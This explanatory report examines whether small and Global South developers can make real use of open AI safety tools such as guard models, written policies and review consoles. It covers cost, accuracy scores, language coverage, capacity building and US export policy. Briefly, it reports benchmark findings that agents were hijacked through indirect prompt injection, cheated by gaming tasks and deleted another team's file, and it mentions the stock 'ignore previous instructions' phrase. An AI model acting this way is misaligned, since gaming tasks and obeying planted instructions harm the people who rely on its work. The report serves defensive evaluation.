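# Can small and Global South AI developers use open safety tools?

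## What open safety tools are and what it takes to use one

Open safety tools are software, models, datasets and test suites that anyone may download and use to make AI systems safer. AI companies, universities and nonprofits publish them, usually for free. The best known are guard models, which label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe so that an application can block, flag or rewrite it. A company with a large safety staff does the expensive training once, and in principle everyone else can use the model.

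People disagree about how far that holds for a five-person start-up, or for a university group in Dakar or Dhaka. Some think releasing the tools for free is enough. Others think the tools do little without money, training and institutions to support them, and some would prefer tools built where they will be used.

### Who the developers are

A small developer here means a start-up, university group, nonprofit or public body that builds on existing models and has few or no safety staff. Many work in the Global South, the usual name for most countries of Africa, Latin America, developing Asia and the Pacific. Small developers rarely train a model from scratch; they fine-tune someone else's (train it further on their own examples) or write an application around it.

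If a developer rents a model over the internet, the provider runs it and can filter its inputs and outputs. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published so that others can run and modify the model. A developer who downloads them doesn't get the provider's filters, only whatever safety behavior training left in the parameters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* pointed out in August 2026 that no lab can enforce a guardrail after the download.

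Models differ greatly in how cautious they are. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It publishes 78 model reports drawn from 17 benchmarks. Several of these concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Whitehead (2026) reported the launch in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, under a headline that put open models last.

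In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, compared with 2.3% for the closed model Gemini 4 Argon. These figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally strong, 94.3% would mean that each had roughly a one-in-six chance of succeeding against Nemotron.

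Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated by gaming the task instead of doing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Two closed models did worse, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan also lists the closed Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%, slightly worse than the best open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. The confidence intervals are wide and four models are a small sample, so the rankings in the middle of the table deserve little weight. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

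Zico Kolter, the firm's co-founder, told TechCrunch that anyone who hosts an open-weight model for staff or customers will want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. Given these numbers, a developer can't assume that it does. A guard model also won't fix everything the tracker measures. In one of the cheating scenarios, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, which a filter for violent or sexual text would not detect.

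### Guard models, test suites and consoles

Guard models get most of the attention, including in the rest of this section. Test suites are collections of prompts or answers, usually with labels, that let a developer measure how often a chatbot or guard model goes wrong. Guard-model makers commonly use HarmBench and ToxicChat. Gray Swan publishes its charts and their data under a free licence but keeps the test items private to stop them leaking into training data. A small developer can look up how a well-known model scored there, but can't run the test on its own fine-tuned version.

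Moderation consoles are software in which people look at flagged items, decide what to do and keep a record. The consoles don't judge text themselves. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit, publishes Coop, a console for reviewing flagged content, and Osprey, an engine that applies a platform's written rules to activity there. ROOST also runs a community of safety practitioners who try out open models, with OpenAI as one of its partners.

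### One message through a guarded chatbot

Suppose a small company runs a farm-advice chatbot on an open-weight model, and a user asks how much of a weedkiller is dangerous to swallow. The user may be a careful farmer, a frightened parent or someone thinking of suicide.

Before the chatbot's model receives the question, the application sends it to the guard model inside a longer set of instructions. For Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen Team, those instructions contain the task definition, the safety policy with its harm categories, the conversation so far and the verdict format (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The guard model returns a severity label and a category, such as "controversial" and "suicide and self-harm".

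The developer has to write the application code that determines what happens next. That code can let the question through, refuse it, show the number of a poison helpline, or queue the conversation for a person to read.

If the question goes through, the chatbot's model writes an answer. The application then sends the question and answer together to the guard model for a second check, because an innocent question can draw a harmful answer. At this stage, Qwen3Guard also labels whether the answer is a refusal. If the answer is labelled "safe", the user sees it. Otherwise, the application blocks it, replaces it or passes it to a person.

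So each message requires two runs of the guard model on top of the chatbot's own. Chatbots normally show their answers word by word, but most open guard models can check only a finished answer, so the developer must either keep the user waiting or risk showing part of a harmful answer. The Qwen Team built a second version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that checks each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot produces it, but it is somewhat less accurate.

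### Fixed categories and written policies

Qwen3Guard is a static guard model, meaning its nine harm categories were fixed in training. They include violence, personal information, copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics". The Qwen Team trained the model on more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and many by a vote among other Qwen models. To identify borderline cases, the team trained stricter and looser versions of the guard on one half of the data, used them to label the other half, and marked examples "controversial" where the two versions disagreed.

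A developer can use a static guard model from the first day, but someone else has set its rules. Qwen3Guard's sexual category covers sexual references and descriptions featuring individuals, so a chatbot that gives contraceptive advice will trigger it constantly. The developer's only simple control is the choice between strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode, which treats it as safe.

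Dynamic guard models read a written policy each time they run and check text against it. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, published in August 2026, argues for them with the example of content that is appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. No single list of categories suits both, and changing a static model's list requires retraining the model.

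Shieldstral takes three pieces of text: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content to judge. The model never writes a sentence in reply. The software reads off the raw scores that the model assigns to the words "yes" and "no", call them y and n, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

score = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

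With y = 2 and n = 0, the score is 0.88, a fairly confident yes. The developer chooses how high the score must be before the application acts.

A platform usually has more than one rule, and checking a message against each one separately multiplies the computation. CoPE-B-S1, an open-weight guard model from the company Zentropi, answers many policy questions in a single pass, and its serving software processes a long policy once and reuses the result for every new message. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) reports a large gain over the model's predecessor, from 0.634 to 0.766, on a benchmark the company designed itself to measure how well a model follows the policy it receives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also accepts the developer's own policy, and it reasons in writing before it decides.

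The flexibility of a dynamic guard model means more work for a small team. The developer, rather than the model's maker, has to decide what counts as harm and define it precisely enough for the model to apply.

### How to read an accuracy score

A guard model can mislabel harmful text as safe (missed harm) or harmless text as unsafe (over-flagging). Makers usually combine both kinds of error into one figure, the F1 score.

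Suppose a guard model checks 1,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 120 messages, 80 of them correctly, so it misses 20 harmful messages and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 out of 120, or 66.7%.
- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the model caught: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 72.7 on a scale of 0 to 100.

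This is plain F1, which measures only how well the model finds harm. Weighted F1 also measures how well it identifies harmless messages, then averages the two scores in proportion to the number of messages of each kind. In the example, the harmless class scores 96.6 and makes up nine tenths of the messages, so weighted F1 is 94.2, more than 20 points higher than plain F1 for the same guard model. A guard model that never flags anything would get a plain F1 of 0 and a weighted F1 of about 85. Anyone comparing two published scores has to check that they are the same kind.

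A guard model's results also depend on what share of the messages are harmful. Suppose the same guard model, with the same error rates, screens messages for a service where only 10 in 1,000 are harmful. It catches 8 of them and flags 44 harmless ones, so more than four in five flags are false alarms, and plain F1 drops to about 26. Most ordinary chatbots probably receive a mix of messages closer to this one than to a test set's.

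Scores also depend heavily on whose test is used. On the English prompt tests in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Meta's Llama Guard 3 averages 79.4 and Google's ShieldGemma 9B averages 70.4. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a guardrails platform, reports the reverse order on the English part of a test called RTP-LX, with 50.0 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.8 for ShieldGemma. The English comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, also puts ShieldGemma ahead, with 66.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 90.3 for ShieldGemma. A developer who relied on only one of these papers to choose between the two models could easily choose the wrong one.

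Part of the reason is that test makers draw the line between harmful and harmless in different places. On ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another English test, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each test. But a developer has to choose one mode, and with either one the average over the same seven tests is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has a single mode. Qwen3Guard is still among the strongest models in the comparison, but its lead in the headline average depends on knowing in advance which mode suits the text.

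### The current tools

The table lists the tools that come up most often. Size is the number of parameters in billions (B), a rough guide to how much memory a model needs.

| Tool | Maker | Type | Size | Licence | Languages claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Meta | Static guard model | 8B; 12B | Meta's Llama community licences | 8, including Hindi and Thai |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Static guard model | 2B, 9B, 27B | Google's Gemma terms | English |
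| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba's Qwen Team | Static guard model | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Apache 2.0 | 119 languages and dialects |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | Dynamic guard model | 3B | Apache 2.0 | – |
| CoPE-B-S1 | Zentropi | Dynamic guard model | – | Open weights | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Dynamic guard model | 21B, 117B | Apache 2.0 | – |
| Coop | ROOST | Review console | No model | Open source | Not applicable |
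| Osprey | ROOST | Rules engine | No model | Open source | Not applicable |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that allows commercial use and modification. Meta and Google set their own conditions, which a developer without a lawyer has to read carefully.

The language column needs more caution than the others. The Qwen Team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but the training data covers them very unevenly. Chinese and English make up 48.5% of the data. Eleven more languages, including Korean, Indonesian, Arabic and Thai, bring the total to 94.4%, and all other languages share the remaining 5.6%. Hindi, Bengali and Swahili are not among the top thirteen. Because labelled safety data is scarce outside the big languages, the Qwen Team used machine translation to produce examples in 15 further languages, with some checking by hand. Neither Mistral AI's list of Shieldstral's highlights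 nor OpenAI's download page for gpt-oss-safeguard names any languages.

### After the download

Getting the files is easy, but a developer who wants a working safeguard still has six jobs to do, most of which are ongoing.

1. Host the model. Starting one takes a couple of commands with standard software, but the machine has to run for as long as the chatbot does. Shieldstral fits on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, while the larger gpt-oss-safeguard fills an H100, a data-centre chip. There are small traps as well. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard work correctly only with OpenAI's own message format, called harmony, and a team that misses this line on the download page will get bad verdicts without an obvious cause.

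2. Write a safety policy, meaning the written rules that say which content the application allows and which it does not. For a dynamic guard model the policy is an input, and Zentropi expects serious ones to run to many paragraphs or pages. A static guard model spares the developer that, but someone still has to read its categories, compare them with what the service is for and decide what the application does in each case. The farm chatbot needs a rule about poisons that no general list will contain.

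3. Set a threshold. A low one catches more harm and raises more false alarms, and a high one does the reverse. The right place depends on the traffic and on which mistake costs more, and the maker can't know either. Zentropi says outright that no calibration suits every platform, since each has a different mix of content. To choose well, a developer needs a few hundred of its own messages with labels it trusts.

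4. Test the whole arrangement on local text. That means messages as users really write them, with their spelling, slang and mixing of languages, and with the harms that matter locally. Translated test sets are a poor stand-in for this. Somebody who speaks the language has to collect the examples and label them, and small teams often have no one to spare.

5. Review the flags. In the example above, 40 of 120 flags were wrong, and behind each was a user who got a refusal for a reasonable question. People need to read at least a sample, correct the mistakes and deal with the cases where someone is in danger. They should also read some of the messages that the guard model passed, because missed harm never shows up in a queue of flags. Coop can organise this work, but somebody has to be on shift.

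6. Keep it current. Attackers change their methods. Kolter recalled, in the interview that InternetUA carried, that it was once enough to tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, and that attackers now write long, elaborate passages that pass for legitimate context. Slang changes, laws change, and makers bring out new versions. Each new version may give different scores to the same text, so the developer has to set the threshold and run the local tests again.

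## The view that open release is enough

People who publish safety tools for free know that developers still have work to do after downloading them. They expect that work to shrink because much of it is the same for every developer, so one team can do it and share the result.

In February 2026, the hosts of a session on open tooling at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi compared open safety tools with the free antivirus software of early personal computing. Antivirus programs turned a hard technical problem into a practical tool, which gave people with no expertise the confidence to work and bank on a computer. The hosts wanted similar tools for checking whether an AI system gives biased medical advice or invents legal precedents. *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists the hosts as the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the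 summit itself, the Mozilla Foundation, ROOST, the UK AI Security Institute and Mistral AI.

The comparison with antivirus software fits the tools themselves better than the judgments they are used to make. One rule can detect a virus in both Dakar and Denver because the file is the same, but a message about where to buy abortion pills may be health advice in one country and evidence of a crime in another. Developers who use safety tools also have to write a policy on what counts as harmful, while antivirus users never had to define a virus.

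### What ROOST and others claim

ROOST grew out of research at Columbia University that received a small seed grant from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. In *ROOST*, Surman and Bdeir trace the idea to an October 2023 open letter in which Mozilla and the Columbia professor Camille François called openness an antidote rather than a poison for AI safety. More than 1,800 people signed the letter.

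François became ROOST's president. ROOST launched in Paris in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, according to its *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025). The founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and several foundations. ROOST set out to give organisations of all sizes free tools for finding, reviewing and reporting harmful material, starting with child safety.

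In *Launching ROOST*, François quotes partners on the difficulty of working without shared tools. The social network Bluesky said it takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars" to match the safety measures of established companies. Discord became convinced that an open system would be better after it lost access to Smyte, a safety service.

ROOST came closest to saying that open release is enough when it announced a guard model from Zentropi in May 2026. It wrote that because its model community gives such resources away, even the smallest and poorest organisation in any country can improve its safety operations. ROOST was promising improvement, but not adequate safety. In the same announcement, it also warned that such a guard model is only as useful as the policies people give it.

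Others make the weaker claim that release helps. OpenUK's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) endorses "tools not rules" as a practical route to good behaviour, if enough engagement and community building go with it. Rao, ROOST's technology chief, writes in *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open* that more capable systems are harder to run, and that small teams may have no engineers to respond to alerts. Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, found general agreement at the summit that countries should share open evaluation tools to avoid spreading limited resources thin. But speakers also said that existing tools lack a Global South focus, and some warned that openness could distract from shortages of talent, infrastructure and governance.

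The people who publish open safety tools rarely argue outright that open release is enough. The claim is still worth testing because funders with limited money have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond the release.

### Why free copies might be enough

The argument starts from the near-zero cost of copying a model. Suppose 1,000 developers each need a guard model that costs $500,000 to train and $5,000 to set up. If they all train their own, they spend $505 million in total. If one of them trains a model and shares it, they spend $5.5 million.

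If n developers each pay a training cost F and a set-up cost s, they spend n(F + s) in total. If they share one trained model, they spend F + ns, which saves (n − 1)F. The saving is the same whatever the set-up cost, but a particular developer can use the tool only if it can afford s. If set-up costs $50,000, a start-up with $20,000 to spend has no guard model, even though the group still saves $499.5 million. The rest of the argument consists of reasons to think that s is small or soon will be.

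One reason is that nobody can take the tool back. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls gpt-oss-safeguard a permanent shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". A developer who builds on it doesn't risk losing access the way Discord lost access to Smyte. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* notes that the Apache 2.0 licence also lets companies keep their own changes to the model private. However, only the version already published is permanent, and OpenAI has no duty to update it.

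A release announced as open also needs an open licence. At the New Delhi summit, the Indian start-up Sarvam AI launched small language models as "open source", but OpenUK found that the licence required written permission for any commercial use. A small company that relied on the "open source" label could have built a product it had no right to sell.

Control also matters in an emergency. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, a statement for an alliance of more than a hundred organisations, describes a break-in at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Closed AI tools couldn't tell defenders from attackers and blocked the investigation. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model, run on its own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. This is a good argument for open weights, but Hugging Face employs the kind of engineers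 that a small developer lacks.

One skilled intermediary can package a tool for thousands of less skilled people. Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) lets users start the model with a one-line command. The firm Montevive needed Shieldstral, Mistral AI's guard model, in a format that did not yet exist, so it converted the model for its own demonstration and published the result as *Shieldstral 1.0 3B ONNX*. Volunteers produced another version, litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, that runs on a phone. Neither needed Mistral AI's permission. However, users are limited by the intermediary's choices. Montevive's version handles only text, although the original also checks images.

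Finally, open safety models are getting cheaper to run. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters at a time, according to Microsoft Foundry's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. CoPE-B-A4B, the Zentropi model that ROOST announced in May 2026, uses about 4 billion of its 25 billion. The two models therefore need about the same amount of computing per token, but gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model and may generate hundreds of tokens before it reaches a decision, while CoPE-B-A4B generates one.

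Shieldstral came out three months later and is small enough to run without a graphics card if traffic is light. Ponak notes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that cost often determines whether a service checks every message or only a sample. Falling prices also help attackers, and Rao expects them to make heavy use of cheap AI.

### The case of gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is the best example of what a release can offer. It is based on Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses on its own products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the company trained Safety Reasoner to label text under written policies, rewarding it when its judgment matched that of human experts.

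Older classifiers are trained on thousands of labelled examples and have to infer the policy behind the labels. Because gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy itself as input, a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could use it to find fake reviews, without labelled training data. If a verdict looks wrong, the developer can read the model's reasoning, find the sentence in the policy that led to the verdict and rewrite it.

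That reasoning needs to be read sceptically. OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), warns that it can contain made-up material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the developer supplied.

OpenAI ran three accuracy tests. In the first, an internal test, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its labels were right under all of them. The second applied OpenAI's internal policies to a moderation dataset that the company published in 2022. The third used ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to an open-source chatbot, and a short policy that OpenAI's staff adapted from internal ones. The table includes the ordinary gpt-oss models, from which OpenAI made the guard models, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

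| Model | Right under every policy (%) | OpenAI's 2022 dataset (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The 46.3% score understates accuracy on individual policies, because a text counts as correct only if the model is right on every policy. If errors are independent, a model that is right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47% with five policies per text. With ten, it would need to be right about 93% of the time to get a similar score. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the column is useful only for comparing models.

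The comparison is somewhat encouraging for small developers, because the 20b model does as well as the 120b model on both public datasets and scores less than three points lower on the internal test. The released models trail Safety Reasoner on that test by 6 and 9 points. ROOST described the release as access to a moderation model "currently used" in major products. OpenAI calls it an implementation of the same approach, which fits the scores better.

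A bigger problem with applying these results to a start-up in Dhaka is that OpenAI wrote or adapted the policies in all three tests, and its experts' judgments shaped the training method. Ponak explains that a guard model can score well because its built-in judgment happens to match the tester's rules, and then fail when someone supplies different ones. ROOST's staff tried gpt-oss-safeguard on various policies and called it skilful, but gave no figures. With Shieldstral, they found that detailed, explicit policies worked better than terse ones. A beginner's policy could therefore produce much worse results than OpenAI's.

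The report has little on languages. OpenAI tested the models on MMMLU, a set of exam questions that professional translators put into 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model averaged 80.9% and the smaller one 76.8%. The larger model scored 84.4% in French, 81.6% in Hindi and 80.2% in Bengali, and its lowest scores were in Swahili and Yoruba. OpenAI says this test covers chat and doesn't directly assess how well the models classify text under a policy.

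OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks, so doing without labelled data can mean lower accuracy. It says the model can also be too slow and expensive to run on everything. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant text, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. A developer who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard still has to find the small classifiers elsewhere.

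### Ready-written policies

The model still needs a policy, and in March 2026 OpenAI tried to remove that obstacle as well. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of policies that developers can paste straight into gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model. They cover six areas:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
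- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

OpenAI wrote them with advice from outside groups, including Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families. OpenAI said that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, because this takes both subject knowledge and a deep understanding of AI. Few five-person companies have both kinds of expertise.

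ROOST collects such texts as "policy packs". Its library also has a Christchurch Call Foundation policy on terrorist and violent extremist content, and ROOST has asked for contributions in other languages that reflect other norms. The copying argument then applies to expertise as well as software. A women's health group in Nairobi could write one good policy on contraception advice, and every health chatbot in the region could start from it.

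Developers still have work to do after an open release. OpenAI calls its policies a starting point, says they omit part of what it uses internally, and leaves developers to translate and adapt them. Adaptation matters for the policy on age-restricted goods, for example, because the legal age for buying alcohol differs between countries and some ban it altogether. Policy packs also differ in structure, and ROOST advises developers to check that a pack suits their set-up before using it. Developers who can't judge the quality of a policy will have trouble telling whether it is still good after they edit it.

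### What should happen if release is enough

If the strong claim is right, four things should be visible among small developers and in the Global South.

- **Cost:** A small team should be able to check every message within an ordinary budget, and the bill should keep falling.
- **Language:** A guard model should apply a policy in Bengali or Swahili about as accurately as in English, without new local data. The makers' own lists already give some reason for doubt: Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* names 12 languages, including Arabic but not Hindi, Bengali or Swahili.
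- **Staff:** Teams without a safety specialist should get a safeguard working with default settings and shared policies, and their error rates should be close to the makers'.
- **Use:** Working safeguards should appear soon after a release, and developers who also receive money or training should do little better than those who receive only the download.

The weaker claim, that release helps, could be true even if all four predictions failed, because it requires only that developers do better with the free tool than they would without it.

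## The view that free tools need money, training and institutions behind them

The second view is that a free tool is of little use unless the developer also has computing power, labelled messages in its users' languages, people who can write and test a safety policy, and somewhere to send a user who is in danger. Supporters of this view therefore want funders to pay for these as well. This support is usually called capacity building.

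### The argument from missing inputs

A hypothetical team of five in Kisumu, Kenya, runs a chatbot that answers pregnancy questions in Swahili, English and a mix of the two. The team has downloaded a good dynamic guard model for free.

Suppose a small developer has everything it needs except enough money for computing. If it can afford to check only one message in four, the other three reach users unchecked.

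Suppose the team has the money but nobody who has ever written a safety policy. Its one-line policy tells the model to block dangerous medical advice. The model flags ordinary questions about bleeding and painkillers, users complain, and the team raises the threshold until the complaints stop. The model then misses more harmful content, but users rarely complain about that.

If the team has a trained policy writer but no labelled Swahili messages, it will have a sensible policy but won't know how well the model applies it. Its only evidence will be the maker's score, which is probably for English.

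Finally, suppose the team has the money, skill and data, and its guard model correctly flags a message from a new mother who is thinking of killing herself. If no crisis line answers at night in her language, the chatbot can do little more than reply kindly.

The effects of such shortages multiply. Let c be the share of messages the team checks, r the share of harmful messages the guard model catches among those checked, and a the share of catches that lead to a useful response. The safeguard then deals with c × r × a of all harmful messages. With r = 0.8, a fully equipped team that checks every message and responds usefully to every catch deals with 80% of them. Checking only a quarter of messages cuts that to 20%. If the model also catches just 40% of harmful messages in Swahili, and the team can respond usefully to half of those catches, the safeguard deals with 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 5%.

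A better guard model also helps a badly equipped team less than a fully equipped one. If r rises by 10 percentage points, the fully equipped team deals with 10 more of every 100 harmful messages, but a team with c = 0.25 and a = 0.5 deals with only 1.25 more. The formula is crude, since a team that checked its riskiest messages first would do better.

People who think open release is enough can accept the formula and still disagree, because they expect smaller models and ready-written policies to make up for the missing inputs. The disagreement is largely about how much these substitutes can make up for. They have probably helped most with a lack of computing power, but they can do little about a lack of crisis lines.

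The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists a lack of specialised programmes, poor research funding and outdated curricula as obstacles to training AI staff in Africa, which by one estimate has 1% of the world's AI talent. Many trained people also leave. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes top talent moving abroad for better-paid or more stable work, so some of the money spent on training benefits employers elsewhere.

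Speakers from other regions described similar problems in *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the transcript of a webinar at Brookings, a Washington think tank. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that many tools for defending against AI-assisted cybercrime cost too much for Southeast Asia. He wanted Western countries and leading AI companies to share smaller models, computing credits and skilled staff. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that Latin American bills, except Brazil's, often require risk evaluations without explaining how to do them.

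### Chege on open-access AI in Africa

On 21 February 2025, Brookings published *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, an essay by Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an African AI research programme. She argues that open-access AI helps but isn't enough on its own. She uses the term for any kind of model sharing, from publishing a model's weights to offering internet access to a model that the company runs itself. She accepts that sharing lets outsiders examine models and fine-tune them for safety, and notes that the number of open-source developers in Rwanda and Nigeria grew by more than 45% between 2022 and 2023.

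Her first objection is dependence on AI companies, which alone decide what to share and with whom. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, told her that he meets scepticism when he asks for access to models. Companies also change their minds, and Chege cites OpenAI and Mistral as firms that retreated from openness. Both have since published open-weight guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral. These releases weaken her examples, but the companies made those decisions by themselves too.

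Developers risk losing access mainly when they use hosted models, since they can keep the models they download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, treats this as a danger, because nobody can recall a harmful model after people have downloaded it.

After downloading a tool, developers still depend partly on its maker. The maker decides which languages go into the training data, whether to fix a weakness that attackers have found, and whether to release another version under the same licence. A developer with engineers and labelled data can do some of this itself by fine-tuning. The team in Kisumu would have to wait for the maker or switch to another model.

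Chege's second objection is the shortage of resources. Few African data scientists have regular access to the graphics chips that AI models run on, though she concedes that these chips are scarce everywhere. Only 51.5% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. Renting a server abroad avoids blackouts at the developer's end, but the developer still has to pay for the server, and users still lose their connections.

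She adds that travel costs and visa rules keep African researchers out of the networks where people share safety knowledge. Safety made up only 2% of AI research worldwide between 2017 and 2022, and most African AI funding appears to go to health, farming and education.

Chege proposes four remedies:

- Researchers should present safety as protection for development projects, for example by showing an education company how misinformation could harm its pupils and its reputation. They could then apply for development money.
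- They should form networks that share computing and research, with support from the African Union.
- They should become experts in tests that model makers need and can't easily do, such as tests in African languages, and offer that expertise in return for access.
- Governments should negotiate for model access in international agreements and press for global commitments to share AI's benefits.

The first remedy is the easiest to start but the least secure, because it competes with clinics and schools for money. The third gives researchers bargaining power only while companies care about the languages the researchers offer to test. Chege herself thinks small-scale efforts by researchers won't be enough without international commitments.

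### What has changed in US policy

Chege based part of her case on the US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (the essay misprints this as 1,026) and exempted 18 allies, none of them African. She worried that African governments would struggle to meet the licence conditions and that their ties to Chinese technology companies would count against them.

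The US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw that rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026 and said it had never been enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that the export category for model weights was also removed. The rule would have done little to protect models anyway. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, it covered only certain advanced models with closed weights.

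Later events better support her wider worry that Washington would control who can use American AI. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

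A start-up in Nairobi that used Fable 5 to screen messages would have lost its safeguard for nearly three weeks, while one that used a downloaded guard model would not have been affected. This is strong evidence for Chege's point about dependence and for the value of open weights.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration has so far treated open models more gently, exempting them from its voluntary review plan, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The plan is unpublished, but *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that it explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict open models after release.

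This could change for Chinese models. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that a senior official did not rule out further action on open-source models because of concerns about China. Qwen3Guard comes from Alibaba, so a developer with American customers might one day have to replace it. Existing copies would still work, so export controls have to act at other chokepoints, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

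The November 2026 rule that ended the Diffusion Rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting conditions. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. The rule also requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, which raises Chege's worry about African ties to China again in a new form. These requirements could make it harder for a country to build the shared computing that Chege recommends, though a small team can still run a small guard model on a graphics card it already owns.

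### Orembo on evidence made elsewhere

A developer with money and chips would still need to find out whether an imported model is safe for local users. Liz Orembo (2026) argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, that countries unable to test imported AI systems have to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

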